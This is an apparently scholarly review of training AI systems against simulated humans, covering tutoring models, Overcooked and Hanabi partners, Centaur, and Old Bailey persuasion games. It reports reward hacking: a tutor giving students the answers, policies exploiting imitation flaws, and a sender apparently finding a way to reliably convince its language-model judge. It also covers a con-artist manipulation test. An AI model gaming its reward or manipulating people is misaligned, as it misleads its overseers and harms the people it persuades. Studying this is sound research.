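Without a penalty, the tutor learned to tell the student the answer in nine conversations out of ten. This earned the highest reward from the simulated student, although a real student who copied an answer would have learned little. The penalty removed most of this behaviour, and the student model was still much more successful than before.

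But even the better scores don't measure learning. The student model's weights never change, and it attempts the same problem with the whole conversation in its context. The score measures how much the conversation helps the model solve that problem, not whether a student could solve a similar one the next week. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues say their rewards mirror long-term learning outcomes, but they didn't test the tutor on real students.

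Their comparison with LearnLM, Google's family of tutoring models, shows why such a test matters. LearnLM 2.0 Flash barely raised the student model's success rate but scored higher than any of the trained tutors on a separate automatic measure of teaching quality. The two measures, neither of which comes from a real student, rank the tutors differently.

Newer work focuses on making the simulated student more realistic. *PEARL* (2026) trains a tutor with a simulator that separates what the student understands from how they decide to respond. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a review of language-model tutors, lists a method that uses different language models to play students of different ability.

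*StudentSim* (2026) offers some evidence that a better simulated student produces a better tutor. The researchers trained a simulator of chess students and used it to provide the reward for training a tutor. They compared this tutor with one that had no reinforcement learning and one whose reward came from GPT-5.4 playing the student. Human experts rated the tutor trained with the specialised simulator highest on accuracy, guidance and personalisation. However, they judged the tutors' explanations, not whether players improved. Measuring improvement would require players to train with each tutor and later take a test on positions they hadn't discussed.

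## Game partners trained with imitations of human players

A simulated student only responds to the tutor, but a partner in a game acts at the same time as the policy, so each keeps changing the situation the other faces. Researchers study this in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks share a small kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it. Each soup earns the team 20 points. At every step, a cook can move in one of four directions, wait, or use whatever is in front of them.

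Systems for competitive games such as Go often learn by self-play, which means training against copies of themselves. This works against people partly because an opponent's mistakes only help the system. In a cooperative game, a partner's unexpected move can hurt both players, so an agent that has trained only with copies of itself may do badly with a person. One alternative is to train the agent with a model that imitates people.

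### The first Overcooked study

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, tried this in five kitchens. For each kitchen, they recorded about 16 games between two people, divided the games into halves, and trained a network on each half by behaviour cloning. In behaviour cloning, the network receives a description of the kitchen and gives a probability for each of the six actions, and training raises the probability of the action the person took. The researchers used one network as the training partner and kept the other to stand in for people in tests.

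They then trained an agent to be a best response to the first network, meaning the policy that earns the most with one fixed partner. If $\pi_H$ is the partner's policy, then

$$\mathrm{BR}(\pi_H) = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\text{score}(\pi, \pi_H)\big]$$

Reinforcement learning finds an approximate best response to a partner by treating the partner as part of the game environment. In four of the five kitchens, the researchers started with self-play and gradually introduced the imitation of a human player. Without this gradual introduction, the agent often failed to learn the game, and the imitation earned all the points.

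When paired with the held-out imitation, this agent scored far higher than agents trained by self-play or in a small population that learned together. An agent trained with the held-out imitation scored higher still, so even the difference between two samples of human play lowered the first agent's score.

Sixty people then played in all five kitchens, each with one of the three agents. The agent trained with the imitation earned significantly more than the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and the population-trained one (p < 0.01). It earned the most in three kitchens and roughly tied with the better of the other agents in the remaining two. The advantage was smaller than in simulation. These results exclude 41 games that were incomplete or in which people mostly got in the agent's way to see what it would do. With the uncooperative games included, the advantage over self-play was not quite statistically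 significant (p = 0.06).

Carroll and colleagues suggest the advantage shrank because people adapt. In one cramped kitchen, the self-play agent always took the same route to the serving counter, and people learned to stay out of its way. The held-out imitation of a human player couldn't learn during a game, so the simulation probably made self-play look worse than it was.

### Where the imitation has no data

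An imitation can predict recorded games accurately and still make many mistakes when it plays. Suppose it makes one mistake in every 1,000 steps in familiar situations. In the worst case, its first mistake leads to a situation so unfamiliar that every later action is wrong too. In a game of 400 steps, it would then make about 70 mistakes on average, compared with 0.4 if its error rate stayed the same. In *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI*, a study of human–robot interaction, Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019) note that such errors can grow with the square of the number of steps.

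Training a best response to the imitation worsens the problem by encouraging model exploitation. The imitation behaves arbitrarily in situations missing from the records. If its reaction in one of them happens to earn points, the policy learns to bring about that situation and rely on the reaction.

A detail of the 2019 study shows how this could happen. The imitations sometimes got stuck, for example by repeatedly walking into the other cook, so the researchers added a rule that an imitation takes a random action after three steps in the same position. If the policy is carrying a dish and meets the imitation in a narrow passage, pushing forward works because the rule will eventually move the imitation out of the way, whereas a real person might stand still or push back.

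The trained agent behaved somewhat like this. In a ring-shaped kitchen, it kept to the shorter path when carrying a dish to the pot, even if a person was in the way. The rule would have rewarded this, though Carroll and colleagues don't link the two, and the self-play agents were stubborn more often.

The researchers also tested a planner that calculated its moves from the imitation's predicted reactions. It did well with the exact imitation it had planned for, but when it played with the held-out imitation, the pair often got stuck in loops for the rest of the game and scored little or nothing. Both players always chose their top-ranked action in this test, which made loops more likely.

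### Starting the imitation from competent play

Behaviour cloning usually starts with random weights, so an imitation trained on too little data may be unable to cook. *Optimal Behavior Prior* (Yang, Carroll and Dragan, 2022) started with a network that had learned to play well through self-play in many different kitchens. The network then only had to learn from the human data how people differ from a very good player, for example by being slower. This assumes that people play more like an expert than like someone pressing buttons at random.

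The researchers took their training data from a simulated person's games in 20 kitchens. In five new kitchens, an ordinary imitation paired with itself delivered no soup, while the imitation that started from competent play came much closer to the simulated person's score. Yet the two imitations had almost the same prediction error. The simulated person waited on more than half of all steps, so the ordinary imitation could get a low error by giving too much probability to waiting. The researchers saw the difference only when they ran the models freely, as Wilson and Collins recommend.

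Agents trained as best responses to the improved imitations scored highest in almost all the new kitchens, though sometimes only narrowly. A best response to the ordinary imitation did worse than plain self-play, so training with a poor enough human model was worse than training without one. Yang and colleagues didn't test any of these agents with real people.

### Varied partners instead of human data

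Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, replaced the imitation with artificial partners. They trained 32 self-play agents that differed only in their random starting weights, and kept an untrained, a half-trained and a fully trained version of each. They trained a new agent to play well with all 96 versions, a method they call fictitious co-play. Agents with different starting weights develop different habits, such as going round the kitchen clockwise or anticlockwise, and the less trained versions represent less skilled people.

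In one study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with a mixture of agents. Teams with the fictitious co-play agent delivered significantly more soups than teams with an agent trained as a best response to an imitation of human players (p < 0.001). People also preferred the fictitious co-play agent, though this preference was barely significant (p = 0.047). The agent trained with an imitation still beat self-play, as in the 2019 ranking.

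When Strouse and colleagues left the less trained, unskilled versions of partners out of training, deliveries with an imitation of human play fell from 10.6 to 4.7 per game. The people in the study spent little time moving, and agents trained only with fully trained partners had rarely played with partners who moved so little.

The comparison may have been somewhat unfair to imitation. Strouse and colleagues recorded only five human games per kitchen and used half of them for the training partner, about a third as much as Carroll and colleagues used. They report that their imitations performed comparably, but more data might have narrowed the gap.

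Fictitious co-play assumes that people's habits fall within the range of the artificial partners' habits, and that people want whatever the game rewards. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example in which the second assumption fails. A person who dislikes onions tries to cook tomato soup, and the fictitious co-play agent adds onions, which makes the soup worthless. All the agent's training partners had learned to maximise the score, so none had such a preference. The paper recommends adding training partners that have preferences of this kind.

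### Staying close to human play in Hanabi

A third remedy keeps the human data but discourages the policy from doing things people rarely do. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) tested it in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. Players give each other a limited number of hints and try to play the cards in order, for at most 25 points. Three wrong plays reduce the score to zero. Players depend on shared conventions about what a hint means, and self-play can produce conventions that no person would guess. For example, Carroll and colleagues mention agents that used the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was playable.

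Hu and colleagues trained an imitation on about 235,000 games from a website. They then made three changes to the usual best response:

- **A stronger imitation:** They let the imitation search ahead for better moves while staying close to human play, and used the resulting games to train partners at several levels of skill.
- **A penalty for unusual moves:** During training, the agent picks the action with the highest value of $Q(a) + \lambda \log \pi_{\text{human}}(a)$, where $Q(a)$ is the expected future score and $\pi_{\text{human}}(a)$ is the original imitation's probability of that action.
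- **A search during play:** The finished agent looks ahead before each move to avoid disasters in unfamiliar situations.

In training, $\lambda$ was 0.1. Suppose people choose one move 50% of the time and another 0.5% of the time. The natural logarithms of these probabilities differ by 4.6, so the agent picks the rare move only if its expected score is at least 0.46 points higher.

The table gives average scores. The first row leaves out the search during play, and the two agents had different training partners.

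| Partner | Plain best response | Agent kept close to human play |
|---|---|---|
| Its own training partner | 23.2 | 23.0 to 23.3 |
| 56 people of mixed skill, one game each | 16.7 | 17.2 |
| Experts, repeated games | 21.2 | 22.2 |

The plain best response had a transfer gap of 6.5 points with the mixed group and 2.0 with the experts. Exploiting the imitation may explain only part of the larger gap, because the imitation was also a better player than the people it represented. It always took its most likely action, which filtered out many human slips, and it averaged 19.7 points when playing with itself, compared with 15.9 in the games it had learned from.

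A large gap also didn't make the agent a bad partner. Human experts averaged 14.5 with the same 56 people, less than either AI agent.

The results suggest, but don't establish, that staying close to human play helped. The two agents did about equally well with the mixed group. With experts, the regularised agent's one-point lead came from 224 games in all and wasn't quite significant (p = 0.097). The increase in perfect games, from 23% to 32%, wasn't quite significant either (p = 0.058). Hu and colleagues didn't have the resources to test the three changes separately, so it isn't clear which mattered. The method also assumes that future partners will resemble the recorded players, and few tasks have so many records.

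Human data may still matter more in Hanabi than in Overcooked. Hu and colleagues report that methods without human data average around 16 points when paired with a similar imitation of human players, compared with about 23 for their two agents. This test favours agents that trained with an imitation, but conventions are also hard to learn without examples.

### Human studies since 2025

Carroll and colleagues speculated in 2019 that self-play might work much better if a single agent had to learn many kitchens. According to *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), Kunal Jha and colleagues found in 2025 that it did, and that their agent could cooperate with people. Zhang and colleagues combined varied kitchens with varied partners. They also trained their agent to predict the kitchen's next state, which requires anticipating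 the partner's move.

In their study, 73 people played with six kinds of agent in two kitchens. The new agent scored significantly higher than all the others, including fictitious co-play and the many-kitchen self-play agent, and people rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating. It had never trained in either kitchen, while four of the other five had trained in those kitchens. One of the four was CoMeDi, another method based on varied partners. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) reports that CoMeDi was the only method to beat an expert human partner in a test with 25 people.

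The 2026 comparison didn't include best responses to imitations, so it doesn't directly update the 2021 result. But the winning method used no human data in training. Zhang and colleagues used an imitation only as a test partner, before the study with people.

Other recent studies show that people are still harder to partner with than artificial agents. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), 40 people played with agents trained with varied, imperfect partners. Teams that included a person generally scored lower than teams of two AI agents, which the paper attributes to differences in people's experience with the game. In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), pairs of people improved from game to game, but teams of a person and an AI agent didn't. People in the mixed teams tended to deliver soups rather than fill pots. An imitation trained on games between two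 people would not reproduce such a change of role.

### Would a theory do better in unfamiliar situations?

A psychological theory makes predictions even for situations with no recorded behavior. Swamy and colleagues tested whether this helps in a simulated driving task, in which a robot car does best by merging in front of another driver. One version modeled the driver as pursuing goals such as making progress and avoiding collisions, and learned from data how much each goal mattered. The other used a neural network to predict the driver's actions without assuming any such goals.

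The theory-based robot merged in front from the start, because its model predicted that the driver would slow down to avoid a crash. The other robot waited for the driver to pass, because its data contained no examples of a driver making room for a merging car. By waiting, it never collected the data that would have corrected it. It caught up only when researchers supplied examples of ideal merges, and it needed about ten times as much data.

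The theory-based robot also did well with simulated drivers who broke its assumptions, but partly by luck. It merged because it wrongly predicted that an aggressive driver would slow down a lot. Merging happened to earn more reward over the whole drive, a benefit that the robot's planning was otherwise too short-sighted to account for. On a real road, the same error could cause a crash.

In Overcooked, the advantage of theory was much smaller. For *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) built a simulated cook that lists the remaining tasks, chooses one and plans a route, with human-like pauses and mistakes. They tested it in unusual situations, such as a kitchen with stray dishes on the counters or a partner who blocks the way. The simulated cook passed 86% of the tests with unusual kitchens and 95% of those with unusual partners.

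Agents trained with this cook didn't learn its sensible behavior. They handled unusual kitchens somewhat better than agents trained with one imitation, but did no better on the other measures. This advantage disappeared when training games started from situations in recorded human games. A group of 20 imitations made better training partners than 20 theory-based cooks, perhaps because the cooks varied too much for the agent to learn from. A mixed group with ten of each gave the best overall results, but no trained agent passed more than 65% of the tests. Like the driving study, these comparisons used only simulated people. Knott and colleagues had tried testing with real players, but found the results too noisy to be useful without a huge sample.

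Combining imitation with search has worked better with real people. The Hanabi agent and AssistanceZero, the Minecraft assistant, both trained with partners that used the two together. Imitation gave these partners human habits, and search added the simple theory that people are trying to succeed.

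## Language models trained to behave like participants in experiments

The imitations of *Overcooked* and Hanabi players each cover one game, and prospect theory and Q-learning each cover one kind of decision. A developer whose assistant has to handle many situations would need a different model of people for each. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) tried to replace these separate models with one language model, Centaur. It predicts people's choices in any psychology experiment that researchers can describe in words.

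### One model for 160 experiments

Binz and colleagues rewrote 160 experiments as text. Each transcript covers one person's whole session, including the instructions and everything the person saw and chose. The data set, Psych-101, contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people, mostly in experiments on learning and decision-making. The participants come largely from rich Western countries.

Centaur began as Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta. Training kept the original weights fixed and adjusted a small set of added ones, equal to 0.15% of the original number. One pass through the data took about five days on a single processor. Training penalised errors only on the words that recorded a person's choice, so the model was not trained to predict the instructions.

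They trained on 90% of the participants and tested on the rest, then tried experiments that were not in Psych-101. In one, a familiar task about spaceships became a story about magic carpets. In another, a choice between two slot machines became a choice among three. A third tested logical reasoning, which no experiment in Psych-101 covers, with questions based on a law school admission test. The table converts their scores into the probability that each model typically gave to the choice a person made.

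| Test | Centaur | Llama before training | Established cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| New cover story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Third slot machine | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | – |

Centaur beat the established models in all but one of the experiments where such a model was available for comparison. The cognitive model fitted to the two-machine task generalized poorly to three machines, where it did barely better than the 33% expected from guessing at random.

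The comparison on new participants favored Centaur. Each cognitive model had one set of parameters for everybody, while Centaur could use a person's earlier choices to adjust to their habits. Psychologists usually fit cognitive models to each individual, as Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*.

### Predicting choices without knowing the task

Much of Centaur's advantage may come from patterns in people's choices that have little to do with the task. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* reports that Centaur beat cognitive models even without a description of the task. In other tasks, however, it did worse than the cognitive models when it couldn't see earlier choices.

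A group at Zhejiang University went further in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025). They took the four tasks on which Centaur had done best and altered the text in three ways:

- **No instructions:** They kept only the record of what happened in the session. Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks.
- **Only the choices:** They also removed the record, leaving a bare list of the person's responses. Centaur still won on two of the four.
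- **Misleading instructions:** They told the model to answer "J" every time. It went on predicting what people had really done, and again won on all four.

The group concludes that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and doesn't truly understand instructions. The best evidence for this is the bare list of choices, which doesn't include what the person was choosing between. However, Centaur did significantly better with the original text on every task, so it uses some of the information in that text.

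I don't think the misleading instruction shows as much. Centaur is meant to predict what a person will do, and the transcript shows that person repeatedly ignoring the instruction. A sensible observer would soon ignore it too. But the result matters to anyone who wants to use Centaur as a simulated person, because designers use the instructions to specify the situation being simulated.

Other critics gave Centaur unusual tasks. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that the model has none of the basic limits of a human mind and therefore behaves in "wildly implausible" ways after simple changes to an experiment. *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind. Others are skeptical*, a news story in *Science* (O'Grady, 2025), reports, for example, that Centaur recalled far more digits than people can and reacted faster than anyone could. An assistant trained against a simulated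 person with such a memory might learn to give long lists of instructions all at once.

The same critics, along with *Not Even Wrong* (2025), object that Centaur explains nothing about the mind even where it predicts well. *Not Even Wrong* adds that such a model would probably fit any data with statistical regularities, whether or not the data came from people. This objection is serious if the aim is a theory of cognition, as Binz and colleagues say it eventually is, but it matters less for training. Namazova and colleagues, though critical of Centaur, note that AlphaFold predicts protein shapes without modelling how proteins fold, and that a simulated participant could be just as useful without explaining anything.

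Still, a policy can learn the wrong behavior from a stand-in that matches human results by a different method. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) had 46 people and many language models press buttons to find the one that lit up red most often. People found it in about 61% of games, roughly the same as the best language models. But every language model was worse than people at choosing which button to test, and the best ones made up for it by drawing better conclusions from what they saw. An assistant trained to help such a model would learn to suggest tests, but a person might benefit more from help drawing conclusions.

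### Letting the model run by itself

Training needs a simulated person who can produce a whole history of choices. A model can predict a real person's next choice well from their earlier ones and still fail to do this, as the earlier example of the repeating model showed. Some invented numbers illustrate how large the difference between the two abilities can be.

Suppose option A pays well for 50 trials and option B pays well for the next 50. A person chooses A until trial 54, notices the change, and then chooses B for the rest. A model that always gives a 95% chance to the previous choice predicts the switch badly but nearly every other choice well. The geometric mean of the probabilities it gives to the person's choices is 92%, which would look excellent. But when the model makes its own choices, it switches between the options regardless of what they pay and picks the better one half the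 time, whereas the person picked it on 96 of 100 trials.

The problem doesn't arise in a task with only one choice, such as a single offer in the Ultimatum Game. But such a task also provides no history to rely on, and Centaur seems weakest without it.

Binz and colleagues let Centaur make its own choices in three experiments, which they called a much stronger test than predicting people's choices. One was the horizon task, in which people choose between two slot machines either once or six times. People explore more when they have more choices left, because they can still use what they learn. Centaur scored 54.1 on average and people scored 52.8, a statistically equivalent result, and it explored uncertain options about as much as people did. In another experiment, it reproduced the variety of human strategies, not just the average one.

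Namazova and colleagues ran the same horizon task and got a different result. They measured how often the simulated participants chose the better machine at each step. Centaur didn't explore more in long games, and its choices didn't improve over the game as people's did. The two groups used different measures, and a model can match people's average score without matching how they reach it. But the task was designed to reveal the effect of game length, so I give this failure more weight than the matching average scores.

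They also tried a task like the invented one above, with payoffs that switched halfway through. In some runs Centaur kept choosing the same option to the end, and in others it seemed to choose at random. The untrained Llama adapted better, although it was worse at predicting choices. Training on people's choices may therefore have taught Centaur to rely on repetition. In this task they compared Centaur with a simulated Rescorla–Wagner learner, not people, but a participant who never notices the switch would be unusual. On a card-sorting test that wasn't in Psych-101, Centaur made many more errors than people, both by sticking to an old rule and by losing track of the current one.

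The original paper's free-running tests and tests on new tasks already answer some of these objections. Before these criticisms appeared, Binz told The New York Times (2025) that "there is quite a bit of generalization happening". Binz also gave Namazova's group feedback on how to use and evaluate the model. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) remains favourable. It describes data from newer versions of Centaur as often hard to tell from human behaviour, and proposes using such models to simulate particular people, such as a 30-year-old with strong obsessive-compulsive traits. But it recommends continually checking any simulator against new human data.

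### Teaching a network the theory first

Several groups have tried to combine the benefits of networks that learn from records and theories written by hand. A network that learns only from records has no other information to use where they are sparse, and errors in a handwritten theory remain until someone fixes them.

The simplest way to combine a psychological theory with human data is to train a neural network first on choices generated by the theory and then on real ones. David Bourgin and colleagues proposed this in 2019, and Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, name it as the closest precedent for their own work. A theory such as prospect theory can easily generate any number of artificial choices. By learning to predict these, the network starts out behaving like the theory. It then trains on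 a smaller number of real choices and learns where people depart from the theory.

This resembles the warm start for exercise notifications, except that here the pretrained network is the model of people, not the policy. It has the same weakness. Real choices can correct the theory only in situations like those the researchers recorded. Elsewhere the network mostly keeps what it learned from the theory, including the mistakes. If the real data contain only gambles for a few dollars, the network's predictions about a million dollars come largely from the theory.

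### Replacing a theory one part at a time

Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, used neural networks to find out which part of a theory was wrong. In their experiment, 862 people chose repeatedly among four options that gave between 1 and 100 points, and the rewards drifted over 150 trials. The experiment produced 617,871 choices.

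They started with the best version of Q-learning they could find, which had six parameters, and a recurrent network that was free to learn almost anything. They then built three models in between:

- **Flexible updates:** A network replaces the equations for updating values, but it sees only what Q-learning sees, which is the latest reward and the old value of the chosen option.
- **Context:** The network also sees the values of the other options.
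- **Memory:** The network keeps its own record of past rewards, separate from the values that determine the next choice.

The table shows how accurately each model predicted new people's choices, where guessing would give 25%. The last two columns describe the models running by themselves: the average number of times in a row a model chose the same option, and how often per block it tried all four options one after another.

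| | Accuracy | Repeats in a row | Cycles through all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 60.6% | – | – |
| Flexible updates | 60.8% | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| Context | 65.4% | 5.5 | 3.9 |
| Memory | 68.3% | 7.5 | 4.6 |
| Free network | 68.3% | – | – |
| People | – | 6.9 | 5.4 |

Better equations of the same kind barely helped. The network that was free to learn any update rule learned one very close to Q-learning, so the problem is the assumption that people remember each option as a single running value. The memory model did as well as the free network while keeping most of the theory's structure. It also behaved most like people when it ran on its own, though it still cycled through the options too rarely.

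People's responses to payoff trends also show why this would matter in training. A Q-learner with a learning rate of 0.3 that values an option at 50 will value it at 51.8 after payoffs of 30 and then 70, but at 64.4 after payoffs of 90 and then 70. Q-learning therefore predicts that, for the same latest reward, people will be more likely to stay with an option whose payoff has just fallen. Eckstein and colleagues found that people were more likely to stay if the previous reward had been lower, as if they expected the rise to continue. Someone who designed a reward schedule with Q-learning would get the direction of this effect wrong, whereas the context and memory models both predicted the direction correctly. CATIE, which produced the winning static schedule in the Choice Engineering Competition, also assumes that people react to trends.

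The method needs a lot of data, and the advantage of the flexible networks grew with the amount. It also fitted one model to everybody, so part of the improvement could come from distinguishing kinds of people rather than describing how each person learns. The method covers only one task. Centaur covers 160 experiments but, unlike this method, doesn't show which assumptions about people it relies on.

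### Rewarding a language model for following an equation

Cheng and colleagues used equations in a third way, as a source of reward. They wanted simulated people who could read an argument in ordinary language but change their minds as a psychological theory predicts. Their setting was a persuasion game based on trials held between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court.

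The sender plays the prosecution, which wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and the receiver plays the court, which wants the right verdict. The sender presents the evidence in three rounds. After each round, the receiver states how likely the defendant is to be guilty and decides whether to convict.

The researchers needed to know how strong each piece of evidence was to calculate what the receiver ought to believe, so they had another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rate it. They then asked 35 people to check and adjust the ratings of 435 pieces. People changed about half of the ratings, and the correlation between old and new ratings was around 0.65 for the prosecution and 0.62 for the defence. That is only moderate agreement, even though people started from the model's ratings.

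### Grether's rule

One of the theories is a distortion of Bayes' rule that the economist David Grether proposed in 1980. With two possibilities, guilty and innocent, it says that

$$\frac{P(\text{guilty} \mid s)}{P(\text{innocent} \mid s)} = \left(\frac{P(s \mid \text{guilty})}{P(s \mid \text{innocent})}\right)^{\beta} \left(\frac{P(\text{guilty})}{P(\text{innocent})}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where $s$ is the evidence. The exponent $\beta$ sets how strongly the person reacts to the evidence, and $\alpha$ sets how much weight they give to what they believed before. When both are 1, this is Bayes' rule.

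Suppose a juror thinks there is a 20% chance of guilt, which is odds of 1 to 4. A witness then gives testimony that is six times as likely if the defendant is guilty. Under Bayes' rule the odds become 6 to 4, or 60%. A juror with $\beta = 0.5$ multiplies the odds by only $\sqrt{6}$, or about 2.45:

| $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Belief in guilt afterwards | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 60% | None |
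| 1 | 0.5 | 38% | Underreacts to evidence |
| 1 | 2 | 90% | Overreacts to evidence |
| 0.5 | 1 | 75% | Neglects the starting odds |

Nearly all the experiments start from a 50% chance of guilt. The starting odds are then 1, and 1 raised to any power is 1, so $\alpha$ makes no difference to the first update. It can affect later updates only if the belief from one round becomes the starting point for the next.

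The researchers also used other rules. In affine distortion, people move only part of the way towards the Bayesian answer, for example from 20% to 40% instead of 60%. In motivated updating, they balance accuracy against staying close to what they already believe. In explanation-based updating, they give evidence more weight when it forms a coherent story.

### Training the receiver

Large language models could follow these rules roughly when a prompt described them, but small ones couldn't. Cheng and colleagues therefore trained three small models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, by reinforcement learning. In each game, the program picked a rule and its parameters, the model read the evidence and stated a belief $\mu$, and the reward was

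$$r = 1 - |\mu - \mu^*|$$

where $\mu^*$ is the belief that the equation gives. If the equation gives 60% and the model says 45%, the reward is 0.85. The training used only cases in which the pieces of evidence were roughly independent, because otherwise nobody could calculate $\mu^*$ exactly.

After training on a mixture of rules, the models' average error on parameters outside the training range fell by 26.5%. For Llama, it fell from 0.237 to 0.175. Training on Grether's rule alone made all three models better at Bayes' rule, which is a special case of Grether's, but worse at motivated updating, where Llama's error rose from 0.19 to 0.26. Training a simulator on one theory of belief can therefore make it worse at simulating people whom another theory describes better.

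The reward measures how well the model agrees with an equation, not with any person's beliefs, so this training can't make the model match people better than the equation does.

### Training the sender on one kind of receiver or several

The researchers then trained the same three base models as senders. GPT-5-mini played the receiver, following a rule described in its prompt. The sender's reward was the receiver's final belief in guilt minus its starting belief of 50%, so the maximum reward was 0.5. One version of each sender trained only against Bayesian receivers, and another trained against a mixture of receiver types.

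There is a theoretical reason to expect the mixture to help. Geoffroy de Clippel and Xu Zhang proved in 2022 that, for a broad class of distortions, no way of updating beliefs is better for the sender than another in every persuasion problem. Cheng and colleagues conclude that a sender optimised for one kind of receiver is not guaranteed to do well against other kinds.

The first three columns of results come from new cases with a mixture of receivers. The last two come from receivers who follow Grether's rule with parameters fitted to real Old Bailey verdicts.

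| Base model | Untrained | Bayesian training | Mixed training | Court-based: Bayesian training | Court-based: mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.286 | 0.406 | 0.455 | 0.257 | 0.440 |
| Qwen | 0.348 | 0.397 | 0.443 | 0.204 | 0.344 |
| Mistral | 0.361 | 0.445 | 0.456 | 0.419 | 0.390 |

Mixed training helped Llama and Qwen by about 12% on the mixed test, perhaps unsurprisingly, since they had trained on those kinds of receiver. More impressively, it also made both better at persuading purely Bayesian receivers, and it helped much more on the court-based test. Mistral gained little on the first test and did slightly worse on the second. The evidence for varied receivers is good but not consistent, much like the evidence for varied partners in *Overcooked*.

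Some of the scores look too good. After Bayesian training, Mistral moved Bayesian receivers by 0.500 on average, with no measurable variation, so the receiver must have ended up practically certain of guilt every time. A court that weighed the evidence would have had doubts about some defendants, so Mistral had probably found a way of presenting cases that reliably convinced GPT-5-mini. This looks like model exploitation, though Cheng and colleagues don't describe it that way. It could arise because the equation is wrong about people or because the language model doesn't follow the equation. Even when the researchers told language models to apply Bayes' rule, under which the order of the evidence shouldn't matter, the order affected their verdicts.

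Varied receivers are also useful for safety tests. In one game, a language model playing a con artist tries to get money from another model that has \$100. Claude Sonnet 4 posed little risk to Bayesian victims but often succeeded with others, especially those who followed Grether's rule, so a test with only Bayesian victims would have missed this.

### Comparing the receivers with real verdicts

Cheng and colleagues took 56,623 historical cases from 446 court sessions and estimated $\alpha$, $\beta$ and a threshold for conviction for each session. For ten of the sessions, they asked language models to reach verdicts using either the fitted numbers or a description of a person with the same tendencies. Claude Sonnet 4 matched 80.2% of the real verdicts when given the numbers and 71.1% when given the description. Four other large models also did better with the numbers, by about 5 to 6 percentage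 points, but Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B did about 2 points worse.

So the equation adds something to a description in words, at least for most large models. But the numbers came from verdicts in the same sessions the models were tested on, so this is a weak test of prediction. The match rates are also hard to judge without knowing how many defendants the court convicted. If it convicted 75%, a program that always output "guilty" would match 75%. And the study treats each session as a single decision-maker, although a jury decided the trial it prints in full.

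### Has anyone tested the result on people?

Of the researchers discussed here, only Cheng and colleagues trained a second system against one of these broader or hybrid models. Their senders never argued with a person, so the study doesn't measure how well the training transfers to people. Cheng and colleagues also warn that such training could help AI systems manipulate vulnerable people, and a sender rewarded for convictions regardless of guilt is already close to doing so.

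Binz and colleagues propose using Centaur to plan experiments, for instance by searching for the design with the largest effect. This is also a search against a model of people, so it would favour designs for which Centaur overestimates the effect. Running the planned experiment with real participants would then expose the error.

The two-option reward task would be a good test of whether a broad model can replace a narrow one. Researchers could train an adversary on Centaur, test it on real people, and compare it with the one that Dezfouli and colleagues trained on their narrower model. The runs in which Centaur never changed its choice are a bad sign. An adversary trained on such runs would learn that it could stop rewarding the target option after the first few trials, but real people would soon try the other option.

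## Chat assistants trained against simulated users

By the early 2000s, researchers were already using simulated callers to train spoken dialogue systems, such as telephone services for finding a restaurant. A typical rule-based caller had a goal, such as finding a cheap Italian restaurant near the station, and a list of things it still had to say. It answered the system's questions according to that goal and hung up once it had an address. Most callers exchanged codes such as "inform: price = cheap" with the system instead of sentences, so the system could train only on conversations that the designers had planned for.

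Few cognitive models can hold a conversation, but language models can reply to anything an assistant writes. The best evidence on whether training transfers to real people in chat therefore comes from studies that use language models as simulated users.

### Changing only the simulated user

Suh and colleagues trained several assistants that differed only in the simulated user they were trained with. Every assistant started as the same language model with 3 billion parameters and had the same training algorithm and judges.

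Each training conversation had a goal, such as making a text more concise, which a language model had extracted from a real conversation. The simulated user was given the goal, but the assistant had to work it out. After at most five exchanges, two other language models, which were also given the goal, each scored the whole conversation from 0 to 10, and the average was the reward.

All four simulated users ran on the same 14-billion-parameter model:

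- Plain role-play: instructions tell the model to act as a user with the given goal. Most earlier projects used this method.
- Real opening: the first message comes from a real person, and the model role-plays the rest.
- Persona: the instructions also include a randomly chosen trait, such as impatience.
- Fine-tuned: the model first trains on the users' side of about 269,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with OpenAI's models. It learns when people stop as well as what they write.

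The researchers then recruited 283 people online to write a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. For at least five turns, they saw replies from two unnamed assistants side by side, picked one and continued from it. The assistant trained with plain role-play won 50.6% of its comparisons with the untrained assistant, no detectable improvement. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned user won 58.1% of its comparisons with the untrained assistant and 57.3% with the role-play one. The margins of error were about 4 percentage points.

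People often described the winning assistant's replies as personal and well organised, though some found them too long or too literary. They liked the thoroughness of the assistant trained with role-play but complained that its replies were stiff and relied on bullet points.

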